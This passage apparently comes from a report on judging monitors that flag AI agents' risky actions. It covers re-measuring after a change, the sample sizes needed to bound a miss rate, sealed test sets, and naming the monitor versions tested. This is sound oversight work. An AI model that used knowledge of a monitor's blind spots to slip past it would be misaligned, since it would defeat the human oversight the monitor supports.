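| Information the monitor receives | The same, if the log contains the added information |
| Agent, users or kinds of task | Keep the results for each kind of action, but measure again how common each kind is |

A developer who changes a system in response to old cases needs new ones to confirm the improvement, even though rerunning the old ones is quick. The running evidence for the new version should start again at 1.

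Frequent updates make a monitor's growing record hard to judge. Showing that a miss rate is below 5% takes at least 59 positives with no misses. If a monitor changes every month and only ten risky actions are confirmed in that time, no single version will collect enough. The developer then has to rely mainly on a sealed set of cases, running it once for each release and replacing part of it each time. The published result should name the version tested, as Anthropic did when it compared Claude Code 2.1.205 with Codex 0.144.5. Anthropic added that OpenAI had released a new version of its monitor the week before, which could change the results.
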